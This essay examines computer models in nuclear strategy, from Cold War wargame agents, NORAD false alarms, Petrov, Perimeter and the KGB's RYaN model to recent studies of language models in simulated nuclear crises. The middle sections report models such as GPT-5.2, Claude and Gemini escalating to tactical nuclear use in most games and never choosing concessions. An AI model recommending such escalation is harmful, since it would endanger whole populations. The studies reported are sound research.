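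The share of games that end in war depends on how often analysts use each plausible Ivan, so it should not be mistaken for the probability of war. Suppose the risk-taking Ivan goes to war in 60 percent of games and the cautious one in 10 percent. If analysts use each in half the games, 35 percent end in war. If they use the risk-taker in only a tenth of the games, 15 percent do. Running more games would not show which mixture is right, and comparing the two Ivans would not reveal an error they share.

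### The base of sand

The Red Agent's decisions also depended on the combat model. In the invented rule above, the Soviet side prepares a nuclear reply if its army is more than 100 kilometers short of its objective. If the combat model puts the army 95 kilometers short when a real army would have been 110 kilometers short, the rule does not apply, and the rest of the game may go differently.

Critics had long doubted that such calculations were well founded. *Models, Data, and War*, a 1980 report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, questioned the foundations of quantitative defense analysis and stressed that human judgment was essential. *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 RAND paper by Davis and Donald Blumenthal, argued that the Pentagon was spending heavily on the technology of combat models while giving far too little attention to whether their contents were valid. The criticism carries weight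 because Davis had spent a decade building a system that relied on such models.

The Gulf War provided a rare test. The Dupuy Institute recounts that in September 1990 an American magazine reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded in a war with Iraq. The press attributed the figures to the Pentagon's computer models, and the administration declined to comment. In the war, enemy action killed about 150 Americans and wounded fewer than 500, so even the lower figure was more than 30 times too high. The estimate may have been based on a different plan of attack, and one war is a small sample. But a large part of the error probably came from Iraqi soldiers surrendering or fleeing, which is hard to predict with a model that counts tanks and guns.

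### Language models as players

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. A designer who uses one no longer has to write rules for the opponent, but can describe a crisis in ordinary words and ask the model what to do, much as RAND's social scientists asked their players. Armed forces have begun buying AI planning tools, which makes it more urgent to know how such models behave in a crisis.

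In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play a simulated world of eight nations, and all five tended to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment to see whether users could prevent this. A small model called Mistral-7B played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, and added instructions of fewer than 50 words. They ran each version ten times:

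| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, standard instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Asked to balance goals against risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Asked to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their results show that a user can make this model calmer, but they tested only one small model and did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. The results are less encouraging for anyone who wants a stand-in for an enemy. If a sentence about de-escalation removes more than half of the opponent's aggression, the user is choosing how aggressive the opponent will be, just as the programmer chose the blocs' desired leads in the toy example.

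### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more capable models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population centers.

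At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level action and 18 percent after actual use.

Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games, in which it usually showed restraint and its opponents took advantage. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent, so testing it only in open-ended games would have been quite misleading. Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline.

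Press accounts reported some of these numbers imprecisely. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the 95 percent figure to threats, but the paper gives that figure both for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for those in which at least one side used tactical weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave 25 percent as the rate of de-escalation after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that figure also covers threats and alerts.

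The rules of the game explain some of the escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough territory won. Civilian deaths did not affect who won, so a win was close to Wiener's "nominal victory on points." A concession could only lose territory under these rules, so it is less surprising that nobody made one. The written scenarios also added pressure. In one, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

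Accidents inflated the number of all-out nuclear wars, the most alarming result. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with something more extreme. At 10 percent, a side that takes ten such actions has about a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's totals for GPT-5.2 include these accidents. The objection is fair, although Payne explains in the text which wars were accidental.

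The rules cannot explain everything, however, because all three models played under the same ones. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 mostly stayed below the nuclear threshold even while it was losing, and that difference must come from the models themselves.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the long game with single decisions so that each question could be asked many times. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. The team turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models each answered every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

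In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose actual use in less than 2 percent of its answers. This looks far more restrained than Payne's result, but these models recommended a single choice in each crisis, while Payne's competed in a long contest in which the more escalatory side gains ground.

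The answers also varied between runs, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models playing North Korea chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for models playing the United States in the same situations. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference could be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies. It could also be a stereotype from the training text, and there is no way to tell which from the experiment.

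A program whose answers vary can still be a suitable stand-in, because five human experts might give five different answers and a real leader might decide differently on another day. But nobody has put these scenarios to human experts, so the right amount of variation is unknown. Consistency does not guarantee a good stand-in either. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

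### Why the models escalate

Researchers know several things that change how much a model escalates, but they do not know where the tendency comes from. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players represent two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. Earlier studies had led League and Dawson to expect a war. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war for several turns, and the researchers had to raise the stakes.

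One possible explanation is the models' training text, which Payne notes includes a great deal of Cold War strategy that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The language of the question may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis in different languages, with the same earlier moves, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may well differ from writing in other languages, but a model's training also differs between languages in many other ways. In that game only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won at once, so the experiment compares how readily models pass up a winning move rather than how they handle deterrence.

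Another possible cause is the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer. In the 2024 experiment, the one model without this training escalated most, which suggests that the training makes models less likely to escalate. Payne thinks it may have given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that a deadline can overcome, but he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

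A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Payne's deadlines came with different stories, so the effect of time pressure is mixed up with that of, for example, a threatened coup. Researchers could run a single story in four versions, with and without a deadline, and with and without the rule that rewards escalation. If GPT-5.2 became aggressive only when it had both a deadline and the reward, the rules would explain much of its aggression.

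An analyst who wanted to know why RAND's Red Agent had attacked could find the rule responsible. A language model will supply a reason if asked, but the reason may not be what produced the choice. But a language model can respond to an offer that no designer listed in advance, which the Red Agent could not do. The CIA has tried using this flexibility alongside human players. Its *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) paired each of six people with an AI agent that had a preset temperament. This resembles both RAND's Ivans and Pool's advice to keep people in the game.

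### Validation without a war

Nobody has fought a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so nobody can compare a program's war with a real one. The long peace provides some evidence, but less than one might hope. Suppose there have been 20 serious crises in which a nuclear power might have used its weapons, and treat them as independent. If a program uses nuclear weapons in a certain share of such crises, one can calculate how likely it would be to get through all 20 without using them:

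| Program uses nuclear weapons in | Chance of no use in 20 crises |
|---|---|
| 1 crisis in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 crisis in 100 | 82% |
| 1 crisis in 10 | 12% |
| 1 crisis in 2 | about 1 in a million |

The record rules out the last program and casts some doubt on the third. It provides little basis for telling the first two apart, although one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Payne's players would fail this test badly if his scenarios were typical crises, but he designed several of them to be desperate.

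Events smaller than a nuclear war offer more data. A program that plays a government should be able to forecast whether that government will recall an ambassador, move troops or accept a ceasefire in the next few months. Researchers can grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If a government backs down in 8 of 10 disputes, a forecaster who says "80 percent" every time scores 0.16 while knowing nothing about the individual disputes. A program has to do better than that to show that it understands them. Even then, skill at predicting troop movements may not carry over to a nuclear war, where leaders would face pressures that no smaller dispute produces.

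Past crises are a poor test for language models because the training data includes how those crises ended. A model that recommends a blockade in October 1962 may only be repeating Kennedy's choice. Researchers would need events from after the model's training or documents that governments have only just released. Historians could test the Red Agent more fairly in this way, by comparing RAND's written war plans with real ones from archives that opened in Eastern Europe after 1989. However, the real plans show what officers prepared, and their leaders might have refused to order it.

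How good a program has to be also depends on its use. If it suggests moves for planners to consider, it only has to produce some good ones, because experts can throw out the rest. Estimating the chance of war requires a program to be right about how often each move would occur. Wargames can meet the lower standard while their users come to assume they meet the higher one, especially when the output is a percentage.

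The most practical test is to compare the program with human players. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Payne adds that the models did not meaningfully adapt their play to different opponents, a serious weakness in a stand-in. Jensen and colleagues want to collect experts' answers to their own scenarios. But if the experts are all American, a model that plays Moscow could match their answers perfectly and reproduce their mistakes about Moscow. Some of the experts should have worked for the government that the program is supposed to represent.

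## Whether people could catch a warning computer's mistakes

Missile-warning computers had a narrower task than the programs that played Soviet leaders. They combined signals from radars and satellites and reported whether missiles were on their way, how many there were and where they would land. No real attack ever came, but the computers produced false alarms, and American officials investigated several of the American ones in detail.

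By the late 1970s the American warning system relied on satellites, which detected the heat of a rocket's engine, and ground radars, which detected the missile itself some minutes later. Something that caused a false reading in one would probably not cause one in the other. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, analyzed the data inside a mountain in Colorado and sent its results to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon.

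If anything looked suspicious, officers held a telephone conference. The Senate inquiry *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described three levels. Duty officers held the lowest, senior commanders joined the next, and the president joined the highest. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, about one every four days. Four cases went to senior commanders and none to the president.

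### Eight minutes to Moscow

An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and nobody could recall it, as controllers could recall a fighter that SAGE had sent up. The time available for judgment was much shorter than the flight. In 1990 an American intelligence board estimated how much warning Soviet leaders would have had. These are the figures in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990):

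| Attack on Moscow by | Warning before the early 1980s | Warning by late 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles based in the United States | about 13 minutes | about 30 minutes |
| Missiles from submarines | 5 to 15 minutes | a little over 15 minutes |
| Pershing II missiles in West Germany | not yet deployed | about 8 minutes |

The improvement in the first two rows came from new long-range radars and satellites. The eight minutes in the last row is a Soviet calculation. The Pershing II could not reach Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources gave its range as 2,500 kilometers instead of 1,800.

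Once their staff had confirmed an attack, Soviet leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to decide on a response. In that time they would have needed to confer, agree and give orders, probably while moving to a bunker. At most three political leaders could authorize a launch, and in the shortest emergencies the general secretary might have had to do it alone. In his memoirs Robert Gates, a former CIA director, put the American president's decision time at three to seven minutes.

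### The moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, days after a new radar station at Thule, Greenland, began operating, NORAD's equipment showed its highest alarm level. The radar had picked up the rising moon. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's official history of the radar network, the staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of where the missiles would land followed it. The radar scanned two layers of sky, and the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower one to the upper, far too slow for a missile. Engineers then changed the system to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer, and later had to do the same for satellites.

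Ray does not say how long the staff took, and other accounts are more alarming. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" and bombers waiting on runways. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) writes that the system reported an attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. An article in the newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961) said that the Canadian officer in charge had asked where Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York, which made an attack seem inconceivable. Ray's account is probably the most reliable on what the equipment did, but official historians also have a reason to make the command's officers look composed.

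### The test attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Engineers had been testing software that imitated such an attack, and the test data somehow reached the operational system. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, so officers could not catch the error by comparing displays.

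People could catch a warning computer's mistakes by comparing its display with the sensor data. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter about the false alarm of November 9, 1979. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites had not detected any launches. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed these contradictions within a minute, and a conference of commanders dismissed the attack in less than six. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the dismissal took eight minutes.

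Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Accounts disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. He wanted to reassure the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the alarm and had the commands' own reports. Later writers may have confused this false alarm with events the following June, when bomber crews did start their engines.

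Brezhnev wrote to Carter that NORAD's false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger." According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Air Force built a separate test center for $16 million so that engineers would no longer test software on the live system.

### A 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. After that, the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

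Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The response still took a while to stop. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior commanders, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. This automatically triggered other preparations, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

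The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check its lines. The messages had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so "000" could become "002" or "200." Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. This produced another false warning, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

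The design of the message was a more serious mistake than the chip, which was cheap to replace. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts, so it added a display that showed this. It also added a program to check outgoing messages and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack. Under most conditions, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) reports that after the second alarm, NORAD stopped using the computer system as its main source of warnings.

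The best-known story about American false alarms comes from one of these nights. As Gates told it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed no launches. Gates linked the calls to the test data of November 1979, but Kimball dates them to June 3, 1980. The June fault turned zeros into 2s, which would fit the figure of 2,200 and is some reason to prefer that date.

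### Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet Union's new satellites produced a false alarm on the night of September 26, 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command center south of Moscow when the computer reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later told the Washington Post that he had decided in about five minutes, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system.

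Petrov had less to check against than the Americans did. Soviet ground radars showed nothing, but by the American board's figures they would have detected missiles only about 17 minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of radar detections in the first five minutes was weak evidence. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as the heat of rockets, and engineers later had the system check their signals against a satellite in a different orbit. Moscow never published an inquiry like the American ones, so much of the story depends on what Petrov and a few other officers said years later.

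Petrov's argument that a real war would begin with a massive attack was sensible but risky. The Soviet leadership feared a small, fast strike on its command posts, which might have begun with a handful of missiles. The argument would also have failed in Colorado in 1979, when the screens falsely showed a massive attack.

Petrov kept a false report of an attack from reaching Soviet leaders with his endorsement, when they would have had about ten minutes to act on it. He had no authority to launch missiles, and the leaders might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had passed on the warning. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore overstates his role when it says that only he stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles.

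### What an alarm is worth

How seriously to take an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. Over a billion days, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would therefore mean an attack.

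This is true even though the system is right on 99.9 percent of peaceful days. If Wright's 99.9 percent was a figure of this kind, it gave NORAD very little reason to believe an attack was under way.

In a crisis, the equipment may be no different, but an attack is more likely to begin with. By the same calculation:

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
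| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

It could be right to dismiss an alarm on a quiet night but wrong to dismiss the same alarm during a crisis. Nobody knows the true figure for the left-hand column, so officers have to estimate it, and asking where Khrushchev was is a crude but reasonable way to do so. A crisis could also make each alarm less informative by causing more false alarms, since both sides would be moving forces and adjusting sensors.

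A second sensor helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If an equally accurate second sensor detects nothing when the first gives an alarm, the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is about 1 in 100,000. On a day when the first alarm alone would mean a 50 percent chance, the lack of a detection by the second sensor lowers it to about 1 percent. The officers of 1979 and 1980 were in effect making this comparison, which works only if there is time to wait until the second sensor should have detected something.

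### Skill or slack

Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that the system put human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes." Hart and Goldwater similarly wrote that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly evaluated the bad data. But GAO's audit *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) said the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis."

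A good deal of evidence supports Brown's view. The designers had deliberately given commanders separate sensors and direct lines to some of them, and officers used these to find the mistakes. Starting a bomber's engines is also a much smaller step than sending it to attack. The bombers needed to get off the ground quickly to survive a real strike, so a cautious commander could order the engines started on doubtful evidence and cancel the order a few minutes later.

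But people did not always follow the procedure. On October 3, 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have brought Brown, Brzezinski and the country's top general into the call. The officers considered doing so but held off, and they were right to depart from the procedure. Odom told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained, as the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts.

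Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. He thought officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that the organization had designed the system badly. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, worried about American plans to launch missiles before any Soviet warhead had landed, because they weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that false alerts were not rare and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

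If Soviet officers had seen American bombers preparing to take off in response to a false alarm, they might have raised their own alert, which Americans might then have taken as confirmation of the original warning. When reporters asked about this danger in 1980, a Pentagon official would say only that he hoped the Soviets had similar safeguards.

Like the long peace between nuclear powers, this run of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. If officers had a 90 percent chance of catching each of five serious false alarms, they would catch all five 59 percent of the time, so the record does not show that they were much more reliable than that. Failing to catch a false alarm would not necessarily have led to war, since leaders still had to decide how to respond. In 1985 GAO reported that false events had continued even after NORAD addressed their known causes.

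The critics are right that time was essential. Officers caught the American mistakes mainly by consulting a source that did not share the error, and they had time to do this in every alarm. The record gives much less reason to trust people to catch a mistake when they have one screen and eight minutes in a crisis. It also doesn't show that they would recognize a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who were confused by stray data in June 1980 could have coped if a real attack had followed.

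### Perimeter

Soviet engineers tried another way to deal with the shortage of time. Their Perimeter system, which went into service in the mid-1980s, was meant to make retaliation certain even if the country's leader was killed. A leader who expected to die in the first minutes of an attack would otherwise have to choose between launching on a warning that might be false and risking no retaliation at all. If retaliation was certain, the leader could wait to see whether anything exploded.

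In the usual description, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If it then lost contact with the leaders and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, told Wired in 2009 that one of its purposes was to keep leaders from acting hastily on a false alarm.

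Accounts differ on whether officers in the bunker had to approve a launch. Yarynich said that people had to make the final decision. In interviews that the Pentagon contractor BDM published in 1995, the missile designer Viktor Surikov said that engineers had designed a fully automatic version but the military had rejected it. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a system that could launch automatically, using sensors for light, radiation and pressure. The men may have been describing different designs or different stages of the project. Russia has not opened its records. For now, the semi-automatic version is better supported, because several people who knew the program described it, but the evidence is not conclusive.

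Even that version only moves the dangerous judgment to the officers in the bunker. They would have had to decide whether silence from Moscow meant that the leaders were dead or that the communication lines had failed, with almost nobody left to ask. Blair was uneasy that so few people would control such a heavily automated launch. It is also unclear whether Perimeter made any Soviet leader more patient, since no false alarm is known to have reached a leader while the system was switched on.

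### Promises of human control

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that governments are most likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. This describes the Soviet Union of the early 1980s well, and it suggests that the countries that feel most vulnerable will find it hardest to keep promises of human control.

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Congress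 passed a law making it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out such a decision. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

These pledges are statements of policy without inspections, and in 2026 human control of nuclear weapons still depends on what each government chooses to do. They mostly concern who makes the decision, though the American wording also covers the information a president receives. Even so, the person deciding can fall into automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgment. Horowitz and colleagues think automation could also give leaders more time by processing warnings faster. The extra minutes would help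 if leaders used them to check a second source, but none of these pledges guarantees that they will have one.

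## Whether a computer model steadied or frightened Soviet leaders

Radars and satellites could detect an attack only once the missiles were in the air. From the late 1970s, the KGB tried to find out much earlier whether the United States was going to attack. It used a computer model to compare the overall strength of the two countries, and it had intelligence officers around the world watch for signs of preparations for an attack. The model and the watch are easy to confuse because both are known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack," or VRYAN, in which the extra letter stands for "surprise."

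The model was supposed to show whether the United States had become strong enough to be tempted to attack, which would normally change over years. The watch was supposed to reveal whether American leaders had decided to attack, which could change in a day.

### From a theory of history to a score

Soviet officials had talked about the correlation of forces long before anyone put it into a computer. In *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), Benjamin Fischer, a CIA officer and historian, writes that a government can change a balance of power by deliberate policy, but Soviet theorists thought the correlation of forces depended mainly on social and historical processes. In the 1970s they were confident that these processes favored the Soviet Union.

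The KGB used a computer model to express the balance between the Soviet Union and the United States as a number. Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the 1990 report of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. In the late 1970s, the KGB reportedly told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance without a computer. The Politburo approved the idea, and the model went into service in 1979.

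The model had a database of 40,000 weighted elements covering military, economic and political strength. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. Gosplan, which had given little help to Glushkov's network, supplied secret figures on the state budget, the labor pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The KGB sent the Politburo a monthly report based on the model.

The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union relative to it:

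- 70: a comfortable margin
- 60: safe from an American first strike
- 45: the Soviet score by 1984
- 40: the critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior

The board did not know the individual elements, but it had heard that the KGB based them on the factors that had decided the Second World War. This was an odd choice for predicting a nuclear attack. In the 1940s, a country with more steel, oil and workers could replace its losses and win after several years. In a nuclear war, most of the destruction might come on the first day, and the number of surviving missiles would then matter far more than the number of workers.

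### How the weights decide the answer

Suppose the Soviet Union scores 80 in military strength, 40 in economic strength and 30 in technology, with the United States at 100 in each. To get a single number, somebody has to decide how much each area matters.

| Area | Soviet score | Weight if economy and technology matter most | Weight if military strength matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 80 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
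| Economic | 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Technical | 30 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Overall score | | 44 | 62 |

The first set of weights gives 16 + 16 + 12 = 44, which is close to the critical threshold. The second gives 48 + 8 + 6 = 62, which is safe, although the facts about the two countries are the same. Analysts could check a figure for steel production but not the weights, because no nuclear power had ever attacked another. With 40,000 elements, a Politburo member would have had little chance of finding the assumptions that produced the 45. TEMPER's users had the same trouble finding the assumptions behind its arms races.

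The score could also fall while the Soviet Union was getting stronger. If Soviet strength grows by 2 percent a year and American strength by 5 percent, a score of 45 drops to about 39 after five years. The Soviet Union is then 10 percent stronger, but its score has fallen below the critical threshold, even if nobody in Washington has considered attacking it.

The KGB's analysts assumed that decisive superiority might tempt the United States to launch a surprise attack. There was some evidence against this. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, although it had few bombs at the time. A weaker country can also deter a stronger one if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. The board thought the model would have shown that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads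 its war aims required. That would have alarmed a Soviet planner, but a quarter is still about 1,500 nuclear warheads, which no American president could have ignored.

### A countdown or a comfort

The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. This is plausible, since engineers learn to trust a calculation about a bridge over an impression of how solid it looks, and the model's critical value of 40 resembles the load at which a beam fails. But engineers find that load by breaking beams, and the KGB had no comparable evidence about the score at which one country attacks another.

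A slow-moving score could in principle have steadied these leaders. When President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March 1983, the speech did not change Soviet oil reserves or the number of American missiles, so it should hardly have affected the score. A leader who trusted the model could have pointed out that the score of 45 was still above the critical level of 40. But a falling score could also have frightened that leader. If it had been dropping by two points a year, he could have calculated that the Soviet Union would reach the critical level in two and a half years.

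The board wrote that it "is not clear" how much the model drove the Politburo's thinking. It found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, and the model apparently had no connection to military plans.

According to a much more alarming passage in its report, the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. American officials blacked out the words just before this when they released the report in 2015, so readers cannot tell whether it was a Soviet policy, one official's opinion or a rumor. The lack of any link to military plans makes a settled policy less likely. Read without knowledge of the redaction and the board's caveats, the passage suggests that a computer nearly started a nuclear war, which the evidence does not support.

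The rest of the evidence about the model is also thin. The board qualified many of the details with "reportedly", and the censors removed most references to its sources. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, described a similar model but placed it in the Defense Ministry. Fischer adds that the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to conclude that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War, but his source is a 1995 newspaper article. The model probably existed, but the exact figures are less reliable than their precision suggests.

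### Parked cars and rare paintings

At a KGB conference in May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and Soviet leader from November 1982, announced the watch for an attack. He said the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Fischer calls the KGB's computer-based assessment a "long-range forecast" and compares the Politburo's reaction to a hurricane alert. If he is right, something besides the model must have made the matter urgent. He suggests American military probes, which began in February 1981. Bombers and fighters flew toward Soviet borders at irregular intervals and turned away at the last minute.

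In February 1983 Moscow sent its London office a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. It wanted to know, for example, how much blood the blood banks held and what the leaders of churches and banks were doing. Officers had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. Moscow expected seven to ten days to pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself, so it hoped to see preparations in time.

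The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) has some sensible entries, such as the delivery of nuclear bombs to aircraft that were not on alert, or a request to NATO headquarters for permission to use nuclear weapons. Others are much weaker, such as an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials leaving dinners early. The American board reported that the KGB also tracked the movement of gold, expensive jewelry and rare paintings.

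The Stasi, East Germany's security service, helped with the watch and kept records that historians can now read. Its *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) counted 292 indicators and said that 226 of them, or 77 percent, were covered "to varying degree." But the same report said that the service had no reliable way to monitor American strategic nuclear forces and needed better coverage of political and military leaders. The percentage weighted all indicators equally, whether they concerned parked cars or missiles, just as the first hamlet scores in Vietnam counted a school as much as the hamlet's defenses.

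Some proposed additions to the list were useless as evidence because they made it almost impossible for the West to look peaceful. More activity by certain Western intelligence officers abroad would be a sign of tension, and so would less. Attempts by Western services to keep to their usual routine were also suspicious if the situation suggested that they should be busier.

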